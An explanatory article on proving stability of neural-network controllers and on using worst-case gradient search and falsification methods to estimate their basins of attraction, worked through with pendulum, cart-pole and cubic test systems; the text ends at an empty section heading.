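# Stability proofs and worst-case search for learned controllers

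## What does it mean for a learned controller to be stable?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors or other actuators. Engineers traditionally derive this rule from a mathematical model of the machine. For a learned controller, a training algorithm instead adjusts the parameters of the rule, usually a neural network, until the machine behaves well in simulation or in trials. Stability loosely means that the machine returns to a target state after a disturbance and then stays there. Most controllers achieve this from only some set of starting states, and much of the work on stability concerns the size and shape of that set.

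Stability is a property of the machine and the controller together. Suppose the controller acts at regular time steps, and let x_t be the state at step t (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity) and u_t the control action. The machine follows x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), and the controller supplies u_t = π(x_t). Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, x_{t+1} = f_π(x_t), which has no free input. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) sets the problem up this way, with π fixed before the analysis starts. In continuous time, the closed loop has the form dx/dt = F(x).

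An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop stays if nothing disturbs it, so f_π(x) = x in discrete time and F(x) = 0 in continuous time. The rest of this section assumes coordinates are shifted so that the equilibrium is at zero.

### Stability, attraction and the basin

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close to it remain close. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. An equilibrium is attractive if every trajectory that starts near enough converges to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attractive.

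Attraction alone does not imply stability. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives a system in polar coordinates with dr/dt = r(1 − r) and dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2). The point r = 1, θ = 0 attracts every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin. But the angle can only increase, so a trajectory that starts slightly ahead of the point travels all the way round the circle before reaching it. A common way to swing up a pendulum is to pump energy into it until it has just enough to reach the top. This method has the same defect, because a small nudge at the top can send the pendulum round a full turn. Tedrake therefore switches to a different controller near the top.

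The basin of attraction collects all the starts that succeed. Write g_t(x₀) for the state that the closed loop reaches at time t from the start x₀. The definition in Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, is

R = { x₀ : g_t(x₀) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

In discrete time, t ranges over the whole numbers, and in continuous time, over the non-negative reals; nothing else changes. A start outside R is a failing start. Many papers call R the "region of attraction". Some, including Richards and colleagues, also use the phrase for any smaller set whose trajectories stay inside it and converge, so a reported "region of attraction" may be only part of the basin.

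Asymptotic stability guarantees that R contains some ball around the equilibrium, but that ball may be too small to matter in practice.

### Why the basin of a pendulum has an edge

Consider a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright. Let θ be its angle from the upright position, m its mass, l its length, g the acceleration of gravity and μ a friction coefficient. Then

ml² d²θ/dt² = mgl sin θ − μ dθ/dt + sat(u),

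where sat(u) is the commanded torque, cut off at the motor's limit u_max. Gravity pushes the pendulum away from upright with torque mgl sin θ. A benchmark version in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a limit of 1 Nm. Here mgl is about 0.74 Nm, so the motor can overpower gravity at any angle.

If the motor can give at most 0.5 Nm, gravity exceeds its limit wherever sin θ is above 0.5/0.74, which is between about 43 and 137 degrees from upright. A pendulum that starts at rest between those angles accelerates away from upright whatever the controller commands. Closer to hanging straight down, the motor can again overcome gravity, but the pendulum still has to cross that range on its way up. A pendulum that starts at 30 degrees with enough outward speed will also pass 43 degrees before the motor can stop it.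 As Tedrake explains, torque in the direction of motion adds energy, so a controller may still be able to bring the pendulum upright over several swings, unless friction is too strong for the motor. A controller trained only to balance cannot be relied on to do this, so its basin is a limited region of the angle–velocity plane around the upright state.

A stronger motor enlarges the patch but cannot make it cover every starting state, at least for a continuous control law. The angles of a pendulum form a circle. Some starts reach the top clockwise and others anticlockwise, and if the command varies continuously round the circle, some starts in between never reach it. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) gives the general argument, which rests on the fact that a circle cannot shrink continuously to a point within itself, and notes that a single jump in the control law removes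 the obstacle. A neural network with the usual activation functions is continuous in its inputs, so the obstacle applies to it if those inputs are the sine and cosine of the angle.

Real hardware usually has tighter limits than the textbook pendulum. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) study a two-wheeled balancing robot 14 cm high, whose battery allows at most 2.0 volts at each motor. They note that this limit alone prevents any controller from stabilising the robot from every state. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) reports that when the torque limit for a simulated pendulum falls from 8.15 to 1.02 times mgl, the region with a proof of convergence shrinks from 505.4 to 457.9. On a path-tracking task, a tighter limit shrinks it from 20.79 to 14.03.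 Each figure measures what the method could prove for a separately trained controller, so the figures indicate the trend in the basins but not their actual sizes.

### What linearisation proves

The standard first test of stability replaces the closed loop with its best linear approximation at the equilibrium. It splits the dynamics into F(x) = Ax + r(x), where A is the matrix of first derivatives at zero and r(x) is the remainder. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts (in discrete time, absolute values below 1), the linear part pulls the state towards zero at a rate proportional to its distance from zero. For smooth F, the remainder near zero is at most a constant times the distance squared, so halving the distance halves the linear pull but quarters the bound on the remainder. Close enough to the equilibrium, the linear pull therefore dominates, and every trajectory that starts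 there converges to the equilibrium.

How close to the equilibrium a system must start in order to converge to it depends on c, which cannot be determined from A. For example, the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + ax³ with a > 0 has the linearisation dx/dt = −x for every a, so the linear test gives the same result for every a. But the system's basin is the interval where |x| < 1/√a. It runs from −1 to 1 when a = 1, a case that Tedrake works through, and from −0.01 to 0.01 when a = 10,000.

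Near the pendulum's upright state, the controller commands little torque, so the torque stays below the limit and sat(u) equals u. The linearised model therefore does not include the torque limit, even though the limit has a large effect on where the basin ends.

Packard, Topcu, Seiler and Balas discuss the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2010): dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂. The eigenvalues at the origin have real part −1/2, so the origin is asymptotically stable. A closed orbit surrounds it. Every trajectory that starts inside the orbit converges to the origin, and every trajectory that starts outside diverges. An engineer cannot determine where the orbit lies from the eigenvalues alone.

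### Inner sets, outer sets and invariant sets

Engineers can rarely write down the basin exactly, so they approximate it with an inner set, which lies wholly inside the basin, or an outer set, which contains all of it. An inner set that is too small only reduces the machine's usable range, but if the set extends outside the basin, the machine may enter a state from which it does not recover. For this reason, Richards and colleagues require that an estimate never label an unsafe state as safe.

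Here, an inner estimate is a set intended as an inner set, with or without a proof. A certified inner region comes with a proof for a stated model of the machine. Certified regions tend to leave out states from which the machine also converges. For a simulated pendulum under a neural controller, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) reports trajectories that converge from outside the certified region, and even from outside the box in which the proof was attempted. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports the same for many starting states of a pendulum whose controller sees only part of the state.

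A forward-invariant set is one that no trajectory leaves once it has started inside. A set can be forward-invariant without lying inside the basin, as the whole state space is whenever some trajectories fail to converge. A set inside the basin also need not be forward-invariant. Packard and his co-authors prove that the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.32 lies inside the basin of the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. Along a trajectory, the squared distance from the origin changes at rate 2(x₁² − 1)x₂², which is positive wherever |x₁| exceeds 1 and x₂ is not zero. This includes part of the disc's boundary, so some trajectories leave the disc before converging. A proof of convergence therefore does not rule out a collision with an obstacle just outside the disc. Methods based on Lyapunov functions (functions of the state that decrease along every trajectory) establish both convergence and invariance, and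 *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) relies on the invariance to establish safety.

The simplest inner set to describe is a ball. For a chosen norm, the largest inscribed ball is the largest ball around the equilibrium that lies wholly inside the basin, and its radius is the distance from the equilibrium to the nearest starting state that fails. The choice of norm matters because a state mixes quantities, such as radians and radians per second, that have no natural common scale. Havens and colleagues measure distance as the length of Cx, where the analyst fixes the matrix C in advance. With C equal to the identity, the ball is an ordinary sphere. Other choices stretch it into an ellipsoid, which can follow an elongated basin more closely, though no ellipsoid will match a basin with a bent or irregular outline.

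### What learning changes

These definitions apply equally to learned controllers and to controllers that an engineer derived by hand. The two kinds differ in how much anyone knows about the closed loop at the end of the design process.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller to raise the average reward over the trajectories that occur during training. States that those trajectories never reach don't affect the average. Havens and colleagues, for example, trained a controller for a cart that balances a two-link pole to keep the pole up from starts near the equilibrium. A high reward on that task is evidence about those starts, but very little evidence about how far the basin of attraction extends. Training runs are also finite, so a controller that lets the machine drift slowly away from the equilibrium can score almost as well as one that converges.

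Detailleur and colleagues trained their network to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step and was too slow for the robot's on-board computer. In hardware tests, the network kept the average position error to 1.68 cm, compared with 2.79 cm for a conventional linear controller. This is a good result for performance, but the tests could not have shown where the basin of attraction ends, because the team started every test inside the region they had already certified.

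The second difficulty is the form of the controller. A linear controller for this robot multiplies each of four state variables by a fixed number and adds the results. An engineer can read those numbers and compute with them on paper. In a typical network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. For any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear rule plus a constant, but the pattern changes across the state space, and the number of patterns grows with the network. Havens and colleagues also study controllers that act on camera images. For the pendulum, the input is the last two frames, 42,336 numbers in all, and no one has a formula for how the frames depend on the state.

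Richards and colleagues write that learning algorithms seldom run on safety-critical systems because they lack safety guarantees. Seven years later, Detailleur and colleagues still call this lack a significant obstacle.

### A closed loop with a known basin

To judge a method that estimates basins, it helps to have a system whose basin is known exactly. The running example in the sections that follow is

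dx/dt = −(1 − x'Mx)x,

where x is a vector with any number n of entries, x' is the same vector written as a row, and M is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that x'Mx is positive for every x other than zero. Havens and colleagues take the example from a 2008 paper by Tan and Packard. It contains no neural network. It stands for a closed loop in which the controller is already part of the equation, and with n = 1 and M = 1 it is the system dx/dt = −x + x³ from above.

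The basin follows from a short calculation. The right-hand side is always a number times x, so every trajectory moves along the straight line through its start and the origin. Only the distance along that line changes, and s = x'Mx measures it. Differentiating gives

ds/dt = −2s(1 − s).

For any starting value s₀ other than 1, the solution satisfies s/(1 − s) = e^(−2t) · s₀/(1 − s₀). There are three cases.

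- If s₀ < 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so s does too. Because M is positive definite, x then converges to zero.
- If s₀ = 1, the rate of change is zero and the state stays where it is. Every such point is an equilibrium, and none of them converges to the origin.
- If s₀ > 1, s grows without limit, and it does so in finite time, at t = ½ ln(s₀/(s₀ − 1)). From s₀ = 2 this takes about 0.35 time units.

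The basin is therefore exactly the set where x'Mx < 1, the interior of an ellipsoid. Convergence is slow near its edge. Starting from s₀ = 0.99, s takes about 4.6 time units to fall to 0.01.

The linearisation at the origin is dx/dt = −x for every M, so it gives no information about the ellipsoid. The largest inscribed ball in the ordinary norm touches the ellipsoid at the ends of its shortest axis and has radius 1/√λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of M. In two dimensions, if M is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the basin is an ellipse with half-axes 1 and ½. The largest inscribed disc has radius ½ and covers half the basin's area. If the analyst instead chooses C so that C'C = M, the largest inscribed ball is the whole basin, but that choice requires knowing M, and no such matrix is available for a learned controller.

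## How does a worst-case search look for starting states that fail?

Engineers can test any starting state by simulating the closed loop from it, even without a formula for the basin. A worst-case search chooses which states to test so that it finds failing ones quickly. In 2022, Havens and colleagues built such a search from a technique for attacking image classifiers, which finds the small change to a picture that most disturbs the network's output. Their version looks for the starting state, within a fixed distance of the equilibrium, that leaves the machine furthest from the equilibrium some time later. Engineers had already used a related search on aircraft, shrinking an ellipsoid of starting states whenever a simulation from inside it failed to converge.

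### From the basin to a maximisation problem

The search begins with a ball of radius r around the equilibrium, the set of all starts ξ with ‖Cξ‖ ≤ r, where C is the matrix that the analyst fixed in advance. No simulation runs forever, so the method replaces convergence with a test after T steps. A start passes if the squared distance from the equilibrium is then at most a small tolerance δ. With L_T(ξ) = ‖g_T(ξ)‖² for that squared distance, the whole ball passes if

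max L_T(ξ) ≤ δ, over all ξ with ‖Cξ‖ ≤ r.

The analyst then bisects on r. Starting with one radius that passes and a larger one that fails, the analyst tests the radius halfway between them. If it passes, it replaces the smaller radius, and if it fails, it replaces the larger one. Ten rounds narrow the gap by a factor of 1,024. The largest radius that passes is the estimate.

Havens and colleagues prove that this test recovers the basin exactly as T goes to infinity and then δ goes to zero. For any finite T and positive δ, the set of starts that pass may differ from the set that converges, so the ball is an inner estimate of the basin but isn't proven to lie inside it.

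Rejecting a ball is much easier than accepting one. Any start with L_T above δ is enough to reject it, but to accept it, the search would have to find the highest value of L_T anywhere in the ball, and L_T can have many local peaks. The usual remedy is to repeat the search from several random points and keep the highest value. This helps in practice but doesn't guarantee finding the maximum.

### Climbing towards the worst start

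Projected gradient search improves a candidate start ξ_k by the rule

ξ_{k+1} = Π(ξ_k + α∇L_T(ξ_k)).

The gradient ∇L_T points in the direction in which L_T rises fastest, and α sets the length of the step. If the step ends outside the ball, the projection Π moves the candidate to the nearest point in the ball.

A short simulation time T gives little evidence of convergence, but with a long T every start well inside the basin ends up close to zero, so L_T is almost flat there. For the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³, the slope of L_T at the start x₀ = 0.71 is about 0.6 when T = 1 and about 10⁻⁸ when T = 10. At T = 10, a step proportional to the slope therefore hardly moves the candidate. On a simulated pendulum, the number of updates this rule needed grew quickly with T.

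Havens and colleagues therefore prefer a second rule, which uses only the direction of the gradient. It replaces L_T with its linear approximation at ξ_k and maximises that approximation over the surface ‖Cξ‖ = r. The solution is

ξ_{k+1} = r (C'C)⁻¹∇L_T(ξ_k) / ‖(C')⁻¹∇L_T(ξ_k)‖.

When C is the identity, the new candidate is the point on the sphere in the direction of the gradient. Searching only the surface makes sense because a growing ball first touches the edge of the basin there. The size of the gradient cancels out of the formula, and on the pendulum this boundary update converged at roughly the same rate for every T.

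The exact solution of the cubic system with a known basin shows how the boundary update moves a candidate. The basin is again the ellipse with half-axes 1 and ½, so M is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. For large T, each update multiplies coordinate i of the candidate by 1 − s₀ + r²m_i, where s₀ is the candidate's value of x'Mx and m_i is the i-th diagonal entry of M, and then rescales the candidate to length r. The second coordinate has the larger multiplier, so it grows relative to the first. With r = 0.4 and a first candidate of (0.32, 0.24), the candidate's angle to the long axis increases from 37 degrees to 50, 63 and then 74 over three updates, approaching the short axis, where the edge of the basin is closest. Every start in this disc converges, so the disc passes. With r = 0.6, a search that begins in the same direction leaves the basin in one update and finds a start that diverges.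 Bisection then converges to the correct radius of ½. A search that begins exactly on the long axis never leaves it, which is one reason to begin from random points.

The ball's shape depends on how the analyst measures distance. If distance is the largest absolute coordinate of Cξ, the ball is a box, and the update sets every coordinate of Cξ to r or −r. If distance is the sum of the absolute coordinates, the update sets one coordinate to r or −r and the rest to zero. On the pendulum, both shapes fitted the basin better than the sphere and the ellipsoid, and the sum-based shape gave the largest improvement.

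### Where the gradient comes from

An analyst who knows the equations of the machine and the controller can compute the gradient by back-propagation, the method that also trains neural networks. The computer simulates the closed loop forward from ξ and stores the states x_0, …, x_T. It then sets p_T = 2x_T and works backwards through

p_t = J_t' p_{t+1},

where J_t is the matrix of first derivatives of f_π at x_t. The last vector, p_0, is the gradient of L_T at ξ. One forward and one backward pass are enough, even for networks with more than a thousand neurons.

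This is not possible for a controller that acts on camera images, because its closed loop has no known formula. The analyst can instead nudge one coordinate of the start at a time by a small ε and run the simulator again:

∂L_T/∂ξ_j ≈ [L_T(ξ + εe_j) − L_T(ξ)] / ε,

where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A machine with n state variables needs n + 1 simulations per gradient. The pendulum has two, so three simulations suffice, however many pixels its controller reads. A search for the worst disturbance of the images themselves would need a simulation for each pixel value, and Havens and colleagues rule it out for that reason.

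### What the tests of 2022 found

The first test used a pendulum and a neural controller for which Yin, Seiler and Arcak had already proved that a certain ellipse lies inside the basin. The search returned a disc and an ellipse that both contained the proved ellipse and covered several times its area. Because the pendulum's state has only two dimensions, Havens and colleagues could also map the true basin by direct simulation, and their estimates matched it fairly closely. The proved ellipse is smaller partly because the proof replaces the network with looser bounds on its behaviour. The search simulates the network itself, but its estimates are not proved. With a larger network that received camera images, the basin and the estimates were much the same.

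The next machine was a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables. With T = 200 and δ = 0.1, the search gave a radius of 0.181 for a controller that receives the state and 0.283 for one that receives camera images. The two networks were trained separately, so the difference does not show that cameras help. The team plotted a slice through the basin with the cart at rest in the centre, and found that the estimates included some starts that do not converge. The tolerance was also loose for balls of this size, because it allowed final states up to about 0.32 from the equilibrium, further than any start in either ball. The test could therefore detect a pole that fell over, but not one that hovered near upright without settling.

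For a cart with a two-link pole, the estimated radii were 0.034 with state input and 0.077 with camera input. A radius of 0.034 corresponds to about two degrees if the whole deviation is in the angle of one link. The team did not compare the estimates with a true basin for this system, which has six state variables. They considered such small values plausible because the double pole is very sensitive to its starting state.

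Havens and colleagues used the cubic system to test how the method scales. Published results for sum-of-squares programming, a technique that proves stability with polynomials, covered this system only up to eight dimensions. The team drew random matrices M in 2 to 1,000 dimensions and compared each estimated radius with the true value 1/√λ_max. They used T = 100 steps of 0.1 time units and δ = 0.01, with ten matrices for each dimension up to 500 and one for 1,000. The estimates tended to be slightly too large, and the error stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew. The team attributes the excess to δ, though a search that misses the shortest axis would also overestimate the radius. The 1,000-dimensional case took less than four hours on a laptop.

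This is good evidence that the computation stays manageable in high dimensions, but weaker evidence that the search is accurate for learned controllers, because the cubic system is unusually easy to search. The multiplier in the boundary update is largest along the shortest axis of the ellipsoid, so the search ends up there from almost any first candidate. A trained network may produce a basin whose boundary has several dents, and the search can settle in a shallow one instead of the deepest.

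### What has followed

Much of the later work still relies on simulation but no longer fixes the shape of the estimate. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to compress the robot's state into a few numbers and another to predict how those numbers change. It then divides the compressed space into cells and builds a graph of which cells lead to which others. The graph separates cells that lead to the desired outcome from cells that lead elsewhere, and marks those that could go either way. *MORALS* applies this method to a humanoid with 67 state dimensions and a three-fingered hand with 96. An earlier version without compression estimated a pendulum's basin with 97% accuracy from 120,000 simulation steps, while a Lyapunov neural network needed 667 million steps to reach 98%. With compression, the estimate also depends on how accurately the compressed model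 reproduces the robot's motion.

*Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) adds disturbances. For each sampled state, the method picks the disturbance that is worst according to the current network, simulates the motion under it, and uses the result to improve the network's description of the region. *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems* (2023) attaches probabilities to its estimate of the region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) searches for worst-case states while the controller is still in training.

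### Other ways to search for failures

Outside control theory, engineers call the search for a failing test "falsification". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Most of these methods treat the system as a black box, so they need only a simulator.

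Random sampling requires only a way to run tests, but if one start in a thousand fails, finding a failure takes a thousand tests on average. A regular grid covers the space more evenly but soon becomes too large as starting variables are added. For a driving controller that performs stunt manoeuvres, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used a full grid of 1,152 trials as the reference for a method that needs fewer trials. This method starts with a coarse grid and adds tests only between neighbouring points where one succeeds and the other fails. It locates the edge of the failure region well, but it can miss a pocket of failures that lies between the points of the coarse grid. In high dimensions, even a coarse grid is impractical. A simulated humanoid with 47 starting variables would need 2⁴⁷ tests, about 140 trillion, to try just two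 values of each.

Guided methods try to find failures in fewer tests by learning from earlier ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compares several of these methods on four trained controllers, each of which failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Failure here means falling, crashing or running out of time, so these tests would not detect a slow drift. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

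| Method | What guides it | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior random testing | The tester's view of which starts are hard | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | Low rewards and unfamiliar states | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | Low rewards and novelty | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
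| QD | Genetic search on rewards and behaviour | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | A generative model of test cases | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Search methods guided by reward did worse than random testing on the cart-pole. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. In the mountain car task, starting states near the failing ones earn low rewards, and MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests on average. Guided methods can also concentrate on one cluster of failures and miss others. QD missed the failures near one end of the cart's track, and G-Model found a mountain car failure in only one of its 20 runs.

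Lin and colleagues' own method, prior random testing, spreads tests evenly but first tries the starts that look hardest, such as those furthest from balance. It had the lowest average in three of the four tasks, although its lead over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid was not statistically significant. Failures often formed solid blocks where the researchers expected them, but some were isolated points elsewhere, which the method found only slowly, through its even coverage.

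When each simulation takes a lot of computation, the tester can search a faster model instead. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a network to predict the probability of failure from each starting state and uses its predictions to choose the next test. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a model to the system's motion, runs a local optimiser on it and then checks the candidate on the system itself. As the paper notes, a candidate can be a valid failure without being the worst one. In both approaches, the faster model may smooth over a small failure region that no test has reached.

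The search can also work backwards from a bad outcome. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) trains a network on a few dozen trajectories to predict how the starting state must change for the system to end at a chosen state. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the remaining error was 10 to 67% after one correction and 2 to 13% after five. The method helps an engineer who already suspects where the machine might end up. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) treats the search for failures as a route-planning problem. Its method needed fewer tests than one-by-one sampling to make a neural car controller fail at avoiding obstacles.

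Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A second learning agent, the adversary, chooses a disturbance at each time step, and its reward favours probable failures as well as easily reached ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues introduced the method to test a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. The method needs a probability model of the disturbances, as *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) also states. It suits a machine that faces gusts or other traffic over time. If only the starting state can vary, the adversary makes a single choice, and the method becomes a search over starting states weighted by their probability. Such a search tends to miss improbable starts, which matter as much as common ones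 for the shape of the basin.

### Motions that never settle

All of these searches have difficulty showing that a controller fails to converge. A simulated collision proves that a collision can happen, but a machine that is still moving after T steps might settle later. Corso and colleagues explain that refuting a claim that something eventually happens therefore takes a formal argument. A periodic orbit provides one, because a closed loop that returns exactly to an earlier state without having reached the equilibrium will repeat the same motion forever.

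*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) looks for such orbits on two standard benchmarks, a pendulum and a cart that must swing a pole up and balance it. An evolutionary search looks for starting states that accumulate the largest penalty over a long simulation. Newton's method then adjusts part of the worst trajectory until it nearly closes on itself.

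The last step is to prove that a true orbit exists near the near-orbit X̄. An orbit is a list of states X in which each state follows from the one before and the last leads back to the first, up to whole turns of the pole. Let G(X) collect all the mismatches, so that G is zero exactly on an orbit. The computer bounds the length of A·G(X̄) by a number Y, where A approximates the inverse of G's derivative. It also finds a number Z such that the map X − A·G(X) multiplies distances by at most Z within a radius r* of X̄. If Z < 1 and Y/(1 − Z) ≤ r*, a true orbit exists within r* of X̄. All the calculations use intervals instead of single numbers, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result.

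Some controllers in the study were short formulas, which engineers favour because they can read them. One published formula brought the pendulum upright from all 100 test starts in the simulator used for its training. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the time step or changed the rule that advances the simulation, some starts ended in permanent oscillation. They proved that periodic orbits exist under several of these changed settings. They also fitted another formula themselves and proved that a periodic orbit exists for it under the original training settings.

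The deep networks did better. On the pendulum, the search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network, only some trajectories with unusually poor scores. On the cart-pole, the team proved that the deep network has periodic orbits at the time step used in training. These are small motions near the upright position that stay at least 0.036 from rest, in a measure combining the pole's angle with the speeds of the pole and cart. An engineer might well accept them, but under the strict definition every starting state on such an orbit lies outside the basin. At half the training time step, the search also found much worse trajectories for the same network, in which the speeds kept growing. The network's average score at that step, 760.9 with a standard deviation of only 18.4, did not reveal these trajectories.

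## Why is the region found by a search only an inner estimate?

A worst-case search returns a ball that usually leaves out much of the basin and may also contain starts that fail. The term "inner estimate" covers both shortcomings, but they have different causes. The ball rarely has the same shape as the basin, so it would leave out some converging states even if the search never missed a failing start. It contains failing starts when the search has missed them.

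### How much of the basin a perfect search leaves out

Suppose a search finds the largest inscribed ball exactly. In the cubic system with a known basin, let M be diagonal with entries 1, …, 1, 4. The basin is then an ellipsoid with n − 1 half-axes of length 1 and one of length ½. The volume of an ellipsoid is the product of its half-axes times V_n, the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions, so the basin has volume V_n/2. The largest inscribed ball has radius ½ and volume V_n/2^n. The fraction of the basin that it fills is

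(V_n/2^n) / (V_n/2) = 1/2^(n−1).

The ball of radius ½ fills half the basin in two dimensions, 1/32 in six and 1/512 in ten, because each long axis contributes a factor of ½. If M instead has entries 1, 4, …, 4, there is only one long axis, and the same ball fills half the basin in any number of dimensions. The radius alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the basin the ball covers.

States outside the ball are undecided and may still be safe. With M = diag(1, …, 1, 4), the starts (0, …, 0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, …, 0) are both 0.6 from the equilibrium, but the first has x'Mx = 1.44 and diverges, while the second has x'Mx = 0.36 and converges. Of all starts at this distance, 44% diverge in two dimensions, but only about 0.6% do in ten.

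Converging states can also lie further out than failing ones in the same direction. Sommerer's *The End of Classical Determinism* describes a particle that moves with friction in a landscape with two wells, at x = −1 and x = 1, separated by a hump. A particle released at rest near the right-hand well settles there. Released from higher up the outer slope, it has enough energy to cross the hump once and settles on the left. From higher still, it crosses twice and settles on the right. A ball around the right-hand equilibrium has to stop at the nearest failing start, so it leaves out all the converging bands beyond.

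A badly chosen shape misses even more of the basin. With M = diag(1, 4), the shape is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If its long axis lies along the basin's short axis, it covers at most a quarter of the basin, whereas the largest disc covers half. All the shapes that Havens and colleagues use are symmetric about the equilibrium. If a machine with one state variable recovers from every start between −0.1 and 10, the largest symmetric interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and covers about 2% of the basin. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that no general method for choosing the best ellipsoid scales to arbitrary dimensions, but they expect that even trying random ellipsoids can improve greatly on a sphere.

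### What failing and passing starts prove

Let r* be the radius of the largest inscribed ball. If a start ξ truly fails, no ball that contains ξ lies inside the basin, so

r* ≤ ‖Cξ‖.

If the analyst has several failing starts, the nearest one gives the tightest bound. This bound holds regardless of how the analyst found that start or how many others the search missed.

In two or more dimensions, passing starts give no corresponding lower bound. A start that converges shows only that the states along its own trajectory converge, and a failing region can lie between the curves traced by any finite number of trajectories. One dimension is an exception because a continuous trajectory from x₀ > 0 to zero passes through every state in between. Two converging starts, one on each side of the equilibrium, therefore prove that the whole interval between them lies in the basin.

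This difference affects how analysts should report their simulations. Seiler, Balas and Packard, in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, simulate random starts on the surface of a large ellipsoid and shrink the ellipsoid slightly whenever one diverges. They report the smallest ellipsoid on which they found a diverging start, which is a valid upper bound even if the search missed other diverging starts. They use a Lyapunov function for the lower bound. Havens and colleagues report the largest radius at which their search found no failure, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

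Bisection, however, ends with two radii close together, the largest that passed and the smallest that failed. If the start that failed at the larger radius truly fails, r* cannot exceed that radius. The reported radius may then be much too large, but it can be too small only by the gap between the two radii. In that case, the search has established an upper bound on r*, almost the opposite of what "inner estimate" suggests.

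Bisection also never corrects a missed failure. Suppose a search passes the radius 0.5 although a failing start lies at distance 0.3. Every later round tests a larger ball. If the search uses the boundary update, which checks only the surface of each ball, it can never find that start.

### Which errors enlarge the ball and which shrink it

A search that stops at a local maximum can miss a starting point from which the controller fails, so the estimated ball is too large. The same can happen when the gradient is too small to move the candidate.

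A short simulation usually has the opposite effect, because the test then counts slow convergence as failure. The one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows by how much. Its basin is the interval from −1 to 1, and from its exact solution, a start inside the basin passes the test if

x₀²/(1 − x₀²) ≤ e^(2T) · δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.01, a perfect search would return a radius of 0.26 for T = 1, 0.90 for T = 3 and 0.998 for T = 5. A stricter tolerance would lower all three radii. In this example, every start that passes converges, so underestimating the region only reduces the machine's usable range.

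Lengthening the simulation removes this error but makes failures harder to find. The starts that converge too slowly to pass occupy the outer 0.2% of the radius at T = 5, but only about the outer ten-millionth at T = 10. For all starts further in, L_T is below the tolerance, so its value gives almost no indication that the edge is near.

A loose tolerance can make the ball too large, because a trajectory may end within the tolerance without ever converging. This cannot happen if every state within √δ of the equilibrium lies in the basin, because a trajectory that reaches such a state will converge, whatever the value of T. In the cubic system, this condition holds whenever √δ is less than r*. The tolerance of 0.01 that Havens and colleagues used can therefore explain their overestimates only for matrices with a true radius of 0.1 or less. To set a tolerance this way for a learned controller,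 the analyst would first have to prove that some small ball lies in the basin.

Testing only the final step can also enlarge the ball. The limit theorem of Havens and colleagues concerns starts that come within the tolerance and stay there from step T onwards, but their test checks the distance only at step T. A machine moving past the equilibrium at that step passes the test if the tolerance is loose enough to allow for its speed. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several possible outcomes, uses a stricter rule. Its program divides the state space into cells, marks those that belong to a known final motion, and counts a start as converged only after the trajectory has spent a set number of consecutive steps in the marked cells. The user still chooses the number of steps and the size of the cells, so even the computed maps that serve as the "true" basin in such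 comparisons depend on a finite rule.

These errors act in opposite directions, so they can cancel. If a short simulation shrinks the ball and a missed failure enlarges it, the radius may be nearly correct on a test system even if the search is unreliable. The errors might not cancel for another controller.

### When a finite simulation proves failure

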